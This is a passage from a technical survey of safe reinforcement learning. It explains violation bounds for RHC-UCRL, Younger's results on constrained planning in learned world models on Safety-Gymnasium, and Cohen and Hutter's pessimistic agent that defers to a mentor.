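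Unlike SageDynX, RHC-UCRL also uses the optimistic estimate for the safety score, so its agent may try a policy that is safe only under a favourable model. The theorem therefore allows violations but limits their total size over $T$ episodes to an amount that grows more slowly than $T$. Safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones in this total. If the total grew as $10\sqrt T$, it would be 100 after 100 episodes and 1,000 after 10,000, so the average per episode would fall from 1 to 0.1 even as the total rose. This may be acceptable for wear on a motor but not for collisions with people. Ganguly and colleagues name zero violations as a goal for future work.

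Their experiments compare RHC-UCRL with RH-UCRL on two small tasks. On cartpole, where the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit and earned slightly more reward, while RH-UCRL persistently exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000. On a pendulum, RH-UCRL earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe range. The experiments used fixed weights of 30 and 50, whereas the weight in the theorem grows with the number of episodes.

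### Constrained planning in a learned world model

An agent trained offline can't test its predictions of harm before it acts on them. Younger (2026) measured how often this leads to violations in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, using the PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In both tasks, a simulated robot must drive to a series of goals without entering hazard zones. In PointGoal2, the harder task, it must also avoid touching any of ten vases. The first violation ends the episode.

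From logged data, Younger trained a world model along with a network that predicts the distance to the nearest violation. Let $h$ be this distance minus a safety margin. Every planned step has to satisfy

$$h_{k+1}\ge 0.95\,h_k,$$

so the robot may use up at most 5% of its remaining clearance per step. With a margin of 0.2 m and a hazard 1.2 m away, that is 5 cm.

Four planners searched the same models under this constraint. The cross-entropy method and MPPI, a related method that weights good samples more heavily, drew 65,536 action sequences per round. Successive convex programming (SCP) repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem close to its current plan. The fourth planner, SCP+MPPI, starts SCP from a plan that a small MPPI search has found. In the main comparison, which covers ten-step plans and margins from 0.1 to 0.5 m, each planner ran 240 episodes:

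| Planner | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| SCP+MPPI | 21% |
| MPPI | 25% |
| Cross-entropy method | 25% |
| SCP | 58% |

The differences among the top three are not significant, and across all six ten-step models they practically vanish.

The safety margin mattered more than the choice among these three. For SCP+MPPI on PointGoal1, as the margin increased from zero to 0.5 m, violations fell from 57% to 7% of episodes, and the average return peaked at 1.9 and then fell to 0.6. Without a margin, 97% of its plans satisfied the constraint in the model, so small optimistic errors in the predicted distance probably caused many of the violations.

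On PointGoal2, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m, but rose to 43% with a margin of 0.5 m. The environment is crowded with hazards and vases, and at the largest margin the planner often found no plan nearby that met the constraint, so it carried out one that violated it. The most pessimistic setting therefore had the most violations, because the planner had no safe fallback.

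With margins of at least 0.1 m, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that had failed the constraint in the model. For SCP+MPPI, a violation followed on about one step in 2,500 after a plan that passed and one in 30 after a plan that failed. Failing the constraint means only that the robot gets too close or approaches too fast, so it is a weaker warning than a predicted collision.

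Younger also compared the return each planner's plans predicted with the return the planner received. All four planners were optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step plans. That is more than SCP+MPPI's average return of 1.30 per episode on PointGoal1. The likely cause is the value network, which all the planners share and which Younger trained to reflect the better actions in the data. Plain SCP had the smallest overestimate at this horizon but was the least safe planner on every model, so comparing only predicted and received returns would not have shown that it was unsafe.

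This comparison includes almost no data from most of the episodes that ended in a violation. To estimate the received return reliably, Younger used only steps that were at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, and about two thirds of the violations happened within the first 300 steps. The results show that reward optimism and violation rates do not always rise and fall together, but not how optimistic the planners were just before a violation. They also come from two simulated tasks, with one trained model per setting.

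### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

All of these methods need someone to specify the harm in advance, as a constraint, a safety score or a distance to measure. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) ask how an agent could avoid harms that nobody has described. Their agent is an idealised Bayesian learner that starts with a countable collection of possible world-models and updates their probabilities as it learns. These models may depend on the entire history of actions and observations.

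At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then finds the policy with the highest expected return in the worst of these models:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu.$$

Here $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models the agent has taken, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. Raising $\beta$ adds less probable models to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

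Such an agent would explore very little alone, so it can let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour according to their probabilities, and computes the return the mentor would earn in that world-model. If this return exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random amount, the mentor picks the action. The mentor also picks the action whenever every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

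The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program of limited complexity can recognise from the history. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor causes it, or it never happens. In this formula, $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true environment $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$.

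Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and the true model $\mu$ predict the same observations, so no data can make $\mu_E$ less probable relative to $\mu$. The probability of $\mu$ is also unlikely to fall far below its initial value. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or defers to the mentor.

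In this design, pessimism about reward protects against harm because the plausible models always include one in which the harm destroys all future reward. The penalty in the vase example did not protect against harm because it depended only on how unfamiliar a route was.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest initially letting the mentor act alone, which should raise the probability of the true environment before the agent takes over.

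The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the mentor never picks action $b$ in the three-action example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never picks it either, although $b$ is the best action. The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. If the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. In the long run its policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no upper bound on how long this takes.

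Protection also ends once an event has happened, even if the mentor caused it by accident. The agent may then cause it again.

No one can run the agent with a rich collection of models, because computing the probabilities and the worst case is intractable. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep some of the agent's caution. The theorem also requires that the collection contain both the true environment and the version in which the event ends all reward. This is a mild assumption for the collection of all computable models, but a practical agent would have to use a much smaller collection, such as an ensemble of neural networks. If every network predicts that the robot never slides, even the most pessimistic one predicts that the vase stays intact.
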